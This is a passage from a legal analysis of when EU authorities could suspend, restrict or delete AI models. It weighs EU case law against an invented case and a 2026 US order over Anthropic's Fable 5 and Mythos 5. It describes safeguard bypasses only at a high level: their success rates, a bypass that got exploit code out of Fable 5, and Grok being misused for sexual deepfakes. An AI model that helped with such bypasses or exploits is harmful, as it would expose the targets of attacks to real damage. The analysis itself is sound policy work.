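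Article 93 of the Act does not specify how strong the evidence of danger must be for a withdrawal. For requests to reduce a risk, it requires "serious and substantiated concern", which is more than a guess but less than an "evident" risk. Article 5(3) of the July regulation does not require an evident risk either. A court would therefore more likely apply a standard close to *Pfizer* than the one in the maize cases, which were decided on the word "evident". A provider would cite the maize cases because they also concerned emergencies.

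The Commission might have trouble relying on the precautionary principle for some kinds of cyberattack. The EU General Court describes it as a principle about public health, safety and the environment. An attack that shuts down a hospital clearly threatens health and safety, but it is much less clear that the theft of credit card numbers does. For purely financial crime, the Commission would have to rely on the AI Act's concept of systemic risk.

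### What would count as a risk assessment for a model

The most useful evidence would be an evaluation of what the model can do, whether the Commission, the provider or outside testers ran it. Under *Pfizer*, the advice behind an assessment should come from independent experts. The Act sets up a scientific panel that can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, so the Commission would be wise to consult it. If there were no time, the Commission could cite *Alpharma* to justify acting without the panel's advice, but it would need reliable evidence from elsewhere.

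In the invented case, the bypass's 30% success rate is relevant to the likelihood of misuse, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 97% chance in ten. Even if the rate were lowered to 10%, the chance over ten attempts would be 65%. A court should therefore not be reassured that most attempts failed.

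The figure does not show how serious the resulting attacks would be. The model might write a complete program for breaking into a power company's network, or explain a flaw that any security textbook describes. *Pfizer* requires an assessment of both likelihood and seriousness, so the testers would have to describe the tasks, have experts check whether the answers worked, and compare the model with tools attackers already have. Without that comparison, the Commission would not know how much the failed safeguards had added to the danger.

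Reports of real incidents would make the case much stronger, as they did for the beef ban, but the Commission would not need to wait for them. It could use the reasoning about Omniscan to argue that a lack of reported attacks proves little, because victims may not know that the attacker used an AI model. But it would also need positive evidence from tests, not just the argument that nobody has proved the model safe. The General Court accepted that kind of argument only because the experts had much more evidence to support their view.

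A demonstrated bypass resembles the failings at the factory in *Acino* because safeguards meant to prevent harm have failed, although nobody has been hurt. The Commission could argue that a potential danger is enough. The comparison is strongest if the bypass also shows that the provider breached its duties under Article 55, because the factory had broken binding manufacturing rules. *Acino* is weaker support for the Commission if the provider did everything the Act required and testers still bypassed the safeguards.

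A bypass alone cannot justify withdrawal in every case. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model completely resistant to bypasses. If so, a rule that any bypass is enough would let the Commission withdraw every model on the market. That rule would amount to the "zero risk" standard that the court rejected in *Pfizer*.

### The bypass in Fable 5

The June 2026 dispute shows how much can depend on the details of a bypass. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic calls this routine defensive work. A company's own security staff do look for flaws so they can repair them, but an attacker can use the same findings.

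Anthropic bases its claim that weaker models could find the same flaws on its own tests of models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it lists as tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 would have done little to hinder an attacker who could use one of the others.

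The company also argues that the bypass got past only the outermost part of its safeguards. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, which created a "safety margin". A trick that gets a harmless request through that margin won't necessarily work for a request to build a cyberattack. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal bypass, one that allows a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

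The government's view of the danger is less clear. The breadth of the order suggests that Commerce Secretary Lutnick thought the danger was grave, though he gave no reasons in his letter. But a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is little evidence that the selected partners who had Mythos 5 would misuse it, so the government presumably had other concerns about that model.

The government's best argument is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities. If researchers could bypass the safeguards in one area within days of the release, others might soon bypass them in a more dangerous one.

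A European court would have to decide whether that fear was a reasonable inference or conjecture. In the Omniscan case, the experts also reasoned from the fact that the metal stayed in the brain to a harm nobody had seen. But they had evidence for the steps in between, such as the rat experiments and a serious disease the metal was known to cause in other tissue. The equivalent here would be a test in which the Amazon technique, or a small variation on it, produced attacks that weaker models could not produce. Anthropic reports that the technique revealed no such ability.

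Anthropic is not a neutral source, but it says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A judge would want to see the centre's own results. If they matched Anthropic's description, the government would have to explain why it restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated so highly.

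An authority could more easily defend an order made in the first few days, because EU courts judge a decision on the information available when the authority made it. Anthropic reported its comparison more than two weeks after the order. If the Commission had acted on the same Amazon report, it could have defended a short suspension as a way to gain time for testing. It would still have needed some assessment of its own. Giving the same prompts to a few rival models would probably take only hours, so a court might fault the Commission for skipping that test.

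The Commission's position would weaken once it had the comparison. When an authority's conclusions differ significantly from a company's expert reports, the EU General Court requires the authority to explain why, and it applies this duty especially strictly when the science is uncertain. The Commission would have to show that the other models could not in fact do the same things, or that Fable 5 posed a further danger that the tests had missed.

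On the public evidence, a European court would probably have accepted a suspension of a few days but not an open-ended withdrawal. Secret government evidence could change that prediction. The bypass in the invented case is more serious because it actually helps with cyberattacks. If an evaluation showed that weaker models could not give the same help, the Commission would probably have enough evidence of danger, even without a known victim.

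Anthropic admits that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria: how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can learn about it. The first two concern how serious the harm could be and the last two how likely it is, so the criteria match what *Pfizer* requires quite well. A standard that companies wrote for themselves would not bind a court, but a regulator that had scored a bypass on these criteria could much more easily show that it had assessed the risk.

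### Where a model is unlike a defective product

A model with weak safeguards usually causes a cyberattack only if somebody decides to carry one out, whereas a contaminated pill can harm a patient who takes it as prescribed. The model's danger therefore depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and what they do when the first attempt fails. Toxicologists can estimate what a dose of gadolinium does to a rat, but no laboratory test can measure how many criminals will be interested in a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. An authority has to combine test results with intelligence about attackers, which it may not want to show the provider.

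The danger a model poses also depends on which other models are available. A medicine remains toxic even if a competitor sells an equally toxic one, but a model that gives attackers a unique advantage in June may give them none by December if rival models have become equally capable. The Commission could respond that the whole group of models is dangerous and act against all of them, as the Council did with antibiotics also used to treat people. It would then need evidence about the whole group, and the Amazon report concerned only Fable 5.

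Evidence about a model can also go out of date quickly because the provider can change its safeguards. Omniscan's ingredients stayed the same throughout the 20 months between the start of the Commission's review and the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A provider could change its safeguards again before the Commission finished writing its decision. The Commission would need to test the version currently on the market, or it might suspend a model over a fault that no longer existed.

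The comparison with products works better for an open-weight model, because downloaded copies stay as they are. An authority that finds a dangerous ability in one copy can assume that the others have it too, much as one contaminated sample casts doubt on a whole batch of medicine. People can also remove the safeguards from their copies, so the evaluation should test what the model can do without safeguards.

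## Whether a less restrictive measure would do

Even with good evidence that a model is dangerous, the Commission would have to show that taking it off the market would reduce the danger and that no milder measure would work as well. The provider could reply that attackers would switch to a rival model, or that a new safeguard would protect people without ending anyone's access.

### When attackers can use another model

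Suitability is usually easy to establish, because a measure only has to contribute to its aim. In *Scotch Whisky Association* (C-333/14, 2015), the Court of Justice considered a Scottish law setting a minimum price of 50p per unit of alcohol. People who drink harmfully buy a lot of cheap alcohol, so the Court said it "does not seem unreasonable" to think the law could reduce harmful drinking, as Pinsent Masons reports.

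A measure may still fail if it has almost no effect. The European Commission's *Practical guide on how to fill in field 9*, which helps national governments justify new product rules, cites the 2007 *Rosengren* case on this point. Sweden had banned people from importing alcohol themselves but let them order it through the state monopoly. The Court found the ban unsuitable for reducing drinking because its effect was so small.

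An order against an AI model could fail for the same reason. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have switched to one of them within minutes. The Commission should therefore compare a model with the best alternative still available, which an attacker would choose. Suppose testers in the invented case try the same tasks on three rival models, using the best known bypass for each. A withdrawal achieves almost nothing if the most helpful rival assists in 28% of attempts, but it removes most of the help attackers had if that rival assists in only 4%.

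The Commission could still defend an order when the gap is small. Unskilled attackers often follow instructions that others have published for one model, and they may need days to find a bypass that works on another. A short suspension would then delay some attacks, which is probably enough to meet the suitability test.

A withdrawal under Article 93 also ends supply only on the EU market, so an attacker in Brazil could go on using the model against a hospital in Lyon. People inside the EU could still reach it through a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Withdrawn medicines rarely raise this problem, because a pill sold only in Brazil does not harm patients in Lyon. The Commission would have to show that a good share of the likely attackers use the model from inside the EU, or persuade the provider to suspend it worldwide.

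Suitability is hardest to show for open-weight models, because the provider cannot recall copies that other people hold. An order can still stop new downloads from the main platforms and keep the model off European cloud services, but it achieves less the later it comes. Only a few hundred people may have the weights three hours after release, while after three months anyone who wants to misuse the model has probably had the chance to download it. The Commission would do better to describe its aim as limiting the model's further spread, which an order can achieve, than as removing the danger.

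Open-weight rivals weaken the case for suspending hosted models too. If anyone can download a model that writes attack code equally well, no order can take that alternative away. Suspending the hosted model would still make attacks harder for people who lack the hardware or skill to run the downloadable one.

### The requirement of consistency

EU law also requires an authority to pursue its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". According to the European Commission's guide, a rule fails this requirement if it covers one situation but not another that poses a similar risk, or if it allows large exceptions without good reason.

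The guide cites the German beer case of 1987, in which Germany defended a ban on all additives in beer by arguing that they were a health risk, especially since Germans drink so much beer. But German law allowed some of the same additives in almost every other drink. The Court of Justice held that a general reference to the risks of additives did not justify stricter rules for beer.

A provider could make the same argument if the Commission withdrew its model but left three equally capable rivals on sale. The Commission would answer that it has to start somewhere and can only act on the evidence it has. That answer is good in the first week, when testers may have examined only one model, but poor after three months unless the Commission has at least tested the others. Limante explains that in the Scottish case, the Court accepted the minimum price as consistent because it was part of a wider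 strategy against alcohol abuse. A plan to test every comparable model would help the Commission in a similar way.

The American government also made a request of OpenAI, which then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. But the older models that could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit stayed available to everyone. This approach was inconsistent if the government was concerned about that particular exploit. It was easier to defend if the concern was what the newest models might do once someone found a more serious bypass.

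Most rulings on consistency concern national rules that obstruct trade between member states, and EU judges would probably give the Commission more discretion than they give member states. Inconsistency alone is therefore unlikely to defeat a short emergency order. It matters more to whether the order is necessary, because the risks the Commission tolerates in rival models show how much risk it considers acceptable.

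### An alternative has to be as effective

An alternative defeats the order only if it is less restrictive and would achieve the aim as effectively. A cheaper but less effective measure fails this test, as does an equally effective one that is no less restrictive, such as replacing a suspension with a security check that almost no customer could pass.

The Scottish case shows how demanding the test can be. The Scotch Whisky Association argued that Scotland could raise alcohol taxes instead of setting a minimum price. The Court of Justice agreed that a tax was liable to restrict trade less, but left the national court to decide whether it would protect health "as effectively as the current legislation" (quoted in The Independent, *Minimum alcohol pricing is against EU law if other policies are available*). MacCulloch (2015), a law scholar at Lancaster University, thought the judgment steered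 the Scottish court quite strongly towards the tax. But the UK Supreme Court upheld the minimum price in 2017 because a tax would have been less effective. A tax would have raised the price of all alcohol, while the minimum price affected mainly the cheap drink that does the most harm.

The authority has to do some of this analysis before it acts. According to the European Commission's guide, governments must examine the plausible alternatives in depth and explain why they rejected them, though they need not analyse every conceivable one. They should also consider whether existing laws already address the problem, and whether the measure covers more products or people than it needs to. The guide is not binding and concerns national rules, so the Commission could argue that an emergency calls for a shorter analysis, but it would be awkward for it to skip a step that it asks of every national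 government.

An alternative also has to be available in time. A filter that will be ready in two weeks would not prevent an attack tomorrow. An order can therefore be necessary when the Commission makes it but no longer necessary two weeks later, even if the model's abilities have not changed.

### From a warning to a full suspension

The Commission could choose from at least seven measures against a hosted model. In the table below, the times for a new classifier and for vetted access to Mythos 5 come from the June 2026 dispute. The other times are rough estimates.

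| Measure | Effect on attackers | Cost to lawful users | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Helps possible victims prepare, but may draw attackers' attention to the bypass | Almost none | Hours |
| New safety classifier | Blocks most uses of a known bypass, though variations may get through | The model refuses more harmless requests | About two weeks for Fable 5 |
| Disabling one function | Works well if the function is separate, such as editing photos, and badly if it is part of a general skill such as coding | Users lose that function | Hours to days |
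| Identity checks | Make attackers easier to trace and ban, though some will use stolen identities | Users lose anonymity, and people without suitable documents lose access | Weeks |
| Access for vetted users only | Keeps out nearly all attackers unless a vetted user misuses or shares access | Most users lose the model | Days with a ready list of customers, two weeks for Mythos 5 |
| Regional block | Stops people in the region who do not disguise their location | Everyone in the region loses the model | Hours |
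| Full suspension | Ends all use of the hosted model | Everyone loses the model | Hours |

The order from mildest to harshest is approximate, because a journalist who needs anonymity might mind an identity check far more than the loss of one function. A provider can also combine measures. For example, it could warn the public on the first day, disable the riskiest function on the second and install a new classifier in the third week. A court should compare the suspension with the best combination, not with each measure separately.

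The fastest measures tend to be the least precise. A provider can switch off a hosted model in hours, but it needs days or weeks to train a classifier that separates attackers from ordinary programmers. A short suspension is therefore easiest to justify as a way to gain time for developing a more precise measure.

An order under Article 93 is in effect a regional block, since the provider can keep the model online elsewhere. A new classifier would normally protect the model everywhere. Because cyberattacks cross borders, the classifier may be more effective against them than the order, even though it is less restrictive.

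### How the June 2026 order ended

The American government replaced its restrictions on both Claude models with milder measures. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 controls, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

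Anthropic had been limiting access to Mythos in this way since April. About 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. A European court might ask why the government could not have exempted the best-known of these firms on the first day. The government could answer that it needed to check the list itself, because officials were worried about at least one foreign partner. That would justify some delay, but two weeks is a long time to keep a security tool from a company like Cisco.

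For Fable 5, the solution was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but this burdens users much less than losing the model would. When it flags a request, users see a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so a programmer usually still gets an answer.

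The 99% figure applies to one technique. An attacker who rewrites the prompt may do better, and the figure doesn't show how much better. To address future bypasses, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, monitor reports of bypasses around the clock and invite outside researchers to submit new ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests the early testing is meant to settle security concerns before a release and so avoid another shutdown.

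The classifier was not ready on 12 June, so it does not prove that the shutdown was unnecessary at the start. A court would want to know what else Anthropic could have done that evening, such as using a cruder filter. Fable 5 already sent blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic might have temporarily extended this to every request to review or debug code. Programmers would have had a weaker model for those tasks for two weeks, but people using Fable 5 to translate letters or study history would have been unaffected. It is uncertain whether Anthropic could have built a reliable filter of this kind in a day.

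The government might argue that it had tried to avoid a compulsory order. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. But a voluntary withdrawal would also take the model away from customers, so requesting one is not the same as trying a less restrictive measure.

### The TikTok ban in New Caledonia

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has explained in some detail when a government may shut down a whole online service. In May 2024 riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. Several people died, armed groups blocked roads, and prisoners mutinied in the capital, Nouméa. On 14 May the prime minister decided to block TikTok across the territory, and the block lasted from the next day until 29 May. Two campaign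 groups, the Ligue des droits de l'homme and La Quadrature du Net, and three individuals challenged it.

The government won on several points. French courts have held since the First World War that authorities may go beyond their ordinary powers in exceptional circumstances, if the measure is indispensable. The Conseil d'État (2025) agreed that the riots were serious enough to qualify, that people had used TikTok to spread calls for violence, and that the platform's algorithms had spread those calls very fast. No other technical solution was immediately available, so the prime minister could lawfully have ordered a temporary block.

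On 1 April 2025, the court annulled the prime minister's decision as a disproportionate interference with freedom of expression and access to information. It held that a government may block an entire service only provisionally, only if no less intrusive technical measure is immediately available, and only for as long as it needs to find one and put it in place. One such measure would be to block certain functions of the app, if necessary with the company's help. The prime minister's decision failed this test because it blocked the service indefinitely, for as long as the disorder continued, regardless of whether a milder measure was possible.

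The block had lasted only two weeks, but the court still ruled against it. The court judged the decision by its terms, which meant TikTok could have stayed blocked for months while a milder solution was available. Verfassungsblog (2025) calls the result a "Pyrrhic victory" for the challengers, since it came ten months after TikTok was back online.

The ruling applies quite easily to an order against an AI model. An order that lasts "until the provider's new classifier passes an independent test, and for no more than ten days" would be much better than one that lasts "until the cyberattacks stop", because attacks may continue for reasons unrelated to the model. The Commission would also need to start looking for a milder measure with the provider at once, because otherwise it could hardly justify a suspension meant to gain time for one.

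By this standard, the American order of June 2026 was badly drafted. It lasted about as long as the TikTok block, set no end date and did not mention a milder measure that would end it. Officials did tell Anthropic privately that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, which is closer to what the French judges required.

The Conseil d'État applied French law and the European Convention on Human Rights, so its ruling does not bind EU judges. The court was also concerned mainly with speech, but it listed the freedom of trade and industry among the rights that a block affects, and its reasoning about duration followed the ordinary test of necessity. An EU court could reach the same result under Article 52(1) of the Charter.

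### The Grok ruling in Amsterdam

A Dutch court has since restricted one function of an AI model, Grok, while leaving the rest available. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could edit any image on the platform with Grok, and many used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

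The companies responded with milder measures. They limited image generation to paying users on about 9 January and announced technical restrictions on editing pictures of real people five days later. They also said they had strengthened their filters against sexual images of children. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, did not think this was enough and asked the court for an urgent ban.

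On 9 March, three days before the hearing, Offlimits gathered evidence by using Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. Grok never checked whether he had agreed. That same day, the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok allowed such images.

In its ruling of 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court (2026) found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. They argued that Grok could not produce sexual images of children, but also that nobody could guarantee full compliance. They had not explained why some of the safeguards apparently did not cover the standalone Grok app. They had repeated Offlimits' prompts and found that Grok refused them, but had tested only the version inside X. The judge also rejected the argument that users, not Grok, make the images, reasoning that xAI controls what Grok can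 do and is therefore the right party to prevent such images.

The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It did not ban Grok. X must stop offering Grok on its platform only if Grok breaches the prohibition, and only for as long as the breach lasts. Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million.

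This was a private lawsuit, and the judge granted largely what Offlimits had asked for without going through the steps of the proportionality test, so the ruling is not direct authority on what a regulator may order. It is more useful as a model for drafting. The Commission could likewise prohibit one dangerous use and threaten a suspension only if the provider fails to stop it. After this ruling, a company that says its new safeguard makes a suspension unnecessary should be ready to prove it with tests that cover every version of the product.

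A narrow order can be harsher than it looks. In *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, Golunova (2026) reads the ruling as barring Grok from X for as long as anyone can exploit it to make illegal images. If a single successful bypass of its safeguards counts, that condition may be impossible to meet. The order in *UPC Telekabel* was less strict, because the internet provider could avoid a penalty by taking all reasonable measures.

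Limiting the order to Dutch residents may not narrow it much either. Offlimits (2026) argues that, since Grok does not check where the people in photographs live, xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it could not separate foreign users from Americans. An order that covers only some people can affect everyone if the provider cannot tell who is covered.

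It is unclear how well the restrictions on Grok have worked. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing a Wired investigation, reports that in June 2026 dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the safeguards were circulating openly. Some of those images may predate the restrictions, so they do not prove that Grok was still making them. But they are a reason not to assume that a measure works just because the provider has announced it.

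Legislators and claimants have also mostly targeted the function. Minnesota banned apps and websites that create sexual images of people without their consent from 1 August 2026, and xAI failed to block the law (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). A British MP, Jess Asato, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

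Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced its existing rules. The Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026 and had not finished it by December. Vergnolle also notes that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports, and that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. A regulator has less reason to accept a promise of better safeguards from a company with that record than from one that quickly fixed its earlier faults.

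Disabling a function worked as a legal solution for Grok partly because almost nobody has a lawful need to undress strangers in photographs. This solution is harder to apply in cybersecurity, because a bank's staff ask a model to find flaws in the bank's software so they can fix them, and an attacker would ask for the same list to break in. If the provider disables the function, defenders lose it too.

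### The invented case, worked through

Suppose the provider in the invented case says a new classifier will be ready in ten days and will cut the bypass's success rate from 30% to 1%. The Commission has to decide what to do both before and after the classifier is ready.

A ten-day suspension has a fair chance of surviving. It is suitable if rival models cannot give attackers the same help and enough of the attackers use the model from inside the EU. Whether it is necessary depends on what else the provider could do immediately. A warning would not stop anyone from using the bypass. Turning off help with security questions might work, but not if the bypass disguises attack requests as ordinary programming and a quick filter misses most of them. If the Commission has confirmed and recorded this, it can say that nothing milder would have been as effective during those ten days.

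The provider's best argument against even this short suspension is that it may be able to keep serving the 3,000 firms while it cuts off the public, since it has contracts with them and knows who they are. The Commission could object that some of these firms run chatbots that anyone can use, so attackers could still reach the model through them. That objection does not apply to an insurance company whose own employees use the model to summarise claims. A court might therefore uphold the suspension for the public but require an exemption, after a few days at most, for firms that use the model only internally and can vouch for their staff.

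An indefinite suspension would be much harder to defend. Under the Conseil d'État's reasoning, it could fail even if a court heard the case on the first day, because the Commission already knew that a milder measure would be ready in ten days and did not make the suspension depend on it. The Commission could easily have written a ten-day order, renewable if the classifier failed its tests.

Once the classifier is working, the Commission would have to explain why 1% is still too much. Arguing that the classifier is not "as effective" as a suspension, which brings the rate to zero, would amount to insisting on zero risk, which the Commission cannot do under *Pfizer*. The classifier only has to achieve the level of protection that the Commission is entitled to demand, and the rival models still on sale are good evidence of that level. If they help attackers in 1% or 2% of attempts, the Commission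 can hardly demand zero from this one.

The 1% figure is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 10% over ten attempts, compared with 97% before the fix, and 63% over a hundred. The provider should therefore combine the classifier with a limit on repeated attempts. If it closes an account after five suspicious requests, each account has about a 5% chance of success. An attacker would then need roughly 355 attempts, or 71 accounts, to get back to the old 97%, and identity checks would make it hard to open that many accounts.

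The Commission should also test the classifier itself. The provider's 1% may apply only to the original wording of the bypass, and the Grok ruling shows that a confident claim can quickly prove wrong when someone tries a different version. If the tests are not finished on the tenth day, a court would probably uphold an extension of a few days. A third or fourth extension would start to look like an indefinite suspension, unless each one was based on a new failed test.

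The answer changes if the danger is mass casualties. Suppose the bypass gets the model to help make a virus that could kill a hundred thousand people. A 1% success rate would then be far too high, because a determined group would make a hundred attempts and one success could be enough for a catastrophe. The Commission could demand a much higher level of protection, and a classifier that lets 1% of attempts through would not provide it as effectively as a suspension.

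It could also take much longer to prove that a fix works. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes. A suspension of several months might pass on these facts, and perhaps one with no fixed end date, provided that the Commission set out what the provider had to show and reviewed the order regularly.

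The Commission would still have to consider narrower measures. Few of the 40 million users need help with virology, so the provider could block the whole subject for everyone except vetted laboratories. Fable 5 already refuses some biology questions and sends them to an older model. If independent tests showed that this block stopped the bypass, suspending the rest of the model would be unnecessary, even for a danger this serious. If attackers could still get through by disguising their questions, a full suspension might be the only measure that worked.

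## Weighing the harm done by suspension, recall and deletion

Even if nothing milder would stop the attackers, an order can fail at balancing, the last step of the proportionality test, if it does more harm than the danger justifies. To show that an order is unnecessary, a provider has to name an alternative that works as well. At the balancing step, it can also argue that the Commission should accept slightly less protection because the additional protection would do too much harm.

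Suppose exempting hospitals from a suspension would leave a small risk that an attacker could use the model through a nurse's stolen login. A suspension with this exemption would protect the public slightly less than a full one, so the option of exempting hospitals doesn't make the full suspension unnecessary. But a judge could still find it excessive to cut off every hospital to remove that small risk.

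### What the Commission has to weigh

EU courts seldom annul a protective measure just because it is expensive, as the Ryanair ruling showed. The Court of Justice had taken the same view in *Fedesa* (C-331/88), a 1990 case about a ban on giving hormones to farm animals, and the judges in *Pfizer* put public health before economic considerations.

The Commission must still consider the harm its measures would do. In 2013 it restricted several pesticides to protect bees, and the manufacturers sued. In 2018 the General Court upheld the restrictions on three of them but largely struck down those on a fourth, fipronil. It held in *BASF Agro v Commission* (T-584/13) that the Commission had not first compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. A court reviewing an emergency order against an AI model would probably accept a short comparison written in a hurry, but it would probably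 not uphold an order issued without one.

On one side is the damage the order would probably prevent, not counting attacks that a rival model would make possible anyway.

The Commission has to weigh this against the provider's lost sales and the harm to firms that depend on the model. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the American order, said its survival was at stake. Older Claude models stayed available, so a court would want to know how well Legion's software worked with one of them.

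Individual users also lose the model's help. A blind person may use it to read letters aloud, and a patient may use it to understand a diagnosis. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB mentions better healthcare, education and access to services among the benefits a model can bring. It was describing a different balancing test, which companies use to justify using personal data, but the same benefits are relevant here.

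Courts can't settle a case by putting health before money if people's safety would suffer with or without the order. The American order, for instance, took Mythos 5 away from cyberdefenders for two weeks. If the Commission did the same, it would have to explain why attackers would lose more than defenders.

### A rough calculation for the invented case

Suppose that a suspension costs each of the 3,000 firms €1,000 a day and the provider €2 million a day in sales, and that access is worth 10 cents a day to each of the 40 million users. A ten-day suspension would cost the firms €30 million, the provider €20 million and the users €40 million, or €90 million in all.

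Suppose also that experts estimate a 2% chance of a major attack through the bypass in those ten days that would cause €10 billion in damage. The expected damage is €200 million. If half the attackers could have used a rival model, the suspension prevents about €100 million of it, slightly more than the suspension costs.

The new classifier cuts the chance that an attacker succeeds within ten attempts from 97% to 10%. Another ten days of suspension would therefore prevent only about €10 million in damage, while still costing €90 million.

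No judge would decide a case on this arithmetic, because the probability of an attack is so uncertain. The suspension would do nine times as much harm as it prevented if the probability were 0.2% instead of 2%, but would prevent eleven times as much harm as it did if the probability were 20%. Manifest error review therefore helps the Commission a great deal, because the judges will not replace its 2% estimate with their own if that estimate is reasonable.

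Money is also a poor measure of harm when lives are at risk. If a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance that a virus will kill a hundred thousand people, the expected toll is a hundred deaths. Lost subscription revenue could hardly outweigh that, though the loss of the model's medical uses might still matter.

### Time limits, review dates and exemptions

A time limit on a suspension starts reducing harm on the first day, because customers can use it to decide whether to wait or switch. A firm that knows the model will be back in ten days can tell its clients to expect a delay. Under an open-ended order, the firm has to start paying for a replacement at once, even if the suspension lasts only a week.

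The EU regulation that banned virginiamycin required the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000. The *Pfizer* judges counted this in the ban's favour, and also noted that farmers could raise animals without the antibiotic, though at greater expense. For a model, however, an expiry date protects the provider better than a review date. If the Commission misses a review, the order stays in force, but an order with an expiry date ends unless the Commission gives reasons for a new one.

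Exemptions can remove much of the harm at little risk. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 firms in the invented case use the model only internally. Exempting them would save €20 million over ten days. Even if the exemption let one attacker in a hundred keep access, it would add only about €1 million in expected damage.

Hospitals, power companies and security teams have the best claim to an exemption, because cutting them off may endanger people. The Commission could also give them two days' notice, but if it gave everyone notice, attackers would know how long they had left. To exempt critical users within hours, the provider would already need a list of them, which the AI Office could ask for in advance.

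### How far each order can be undone

A provider can quickly switch a suspended hosted model back on, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The effects on others may last longer, since customers who have moved to a rival may not return and a firm that went bankrupt during the suspension will not reopen.

A withdrawal is technically as easy to reverse as a suspension, but the order doesn't provide for the model's return. The provider has to persuade the Commission to change its decision or win in court, and by then the model may be out of date. Recalling a hosted model has much the same effect. If a provider recalls an open-weight model, users who deleted their copies can download it again later, but they may have lost months of work adapting it.

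A court that annuls a deletion order cannot restore weights the provider has already deleted. Judges should therefore require stronger reasons for deletion than for a suspension based on the same danger, and a provider would have good grounds to ask for a ruling before it deletes anything.

### What deleting the weights destroys

A model's weights are the product of a training run that can take months on thousands of specialised processors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If the weights were deleted, a provider that kept its data and code could train again, but it would get a different model, because training starts from random numbers and small differences along the way change the weights. The new model would probably have similar abilities, but the provider would have to repeat its safety tests and its customers would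 have to check their products again.

The case for deletion as a safety measure is weaker if the provider can soon train an equally dangerous model. If retraining takes four months, deletion reduces the danger for only about four months unless another order forbids retraining. A four-month suspension would do the same without destroying the model.

Deletion is also hard to complete. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, throughout training. The provider keeps backups and runs copies in several data centres, some of which belong to other companies. It may also have made compressed versions that run faster. If an order mentions only "the model", the parties could dispute whether it covers any of these.

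It is even less clear how far an order covers models derived from the original. Developers often copy a model's weights and train them further for a special purpose, such as reading medical scans. They also train smaller models on its answers, which passes on some of its abilities without copying its weights. After the Everalbum settlement, the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asked how far the duty to delete extended to derived models, and whether deletion destroyed the company's intellectual property rights or only one use of them.

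Investigators would lose evidence as well. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, police might want to repeat the prompts and see how it answered. The AI Office would need the weights to find out why the safeguards failed and whether other models have the same fault. The provider would need them to show a court that the Commission's tests were wrong. Logs of past conversations would help, but investigators couldn't use them to test new prompts.

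### Sealing the weights instead

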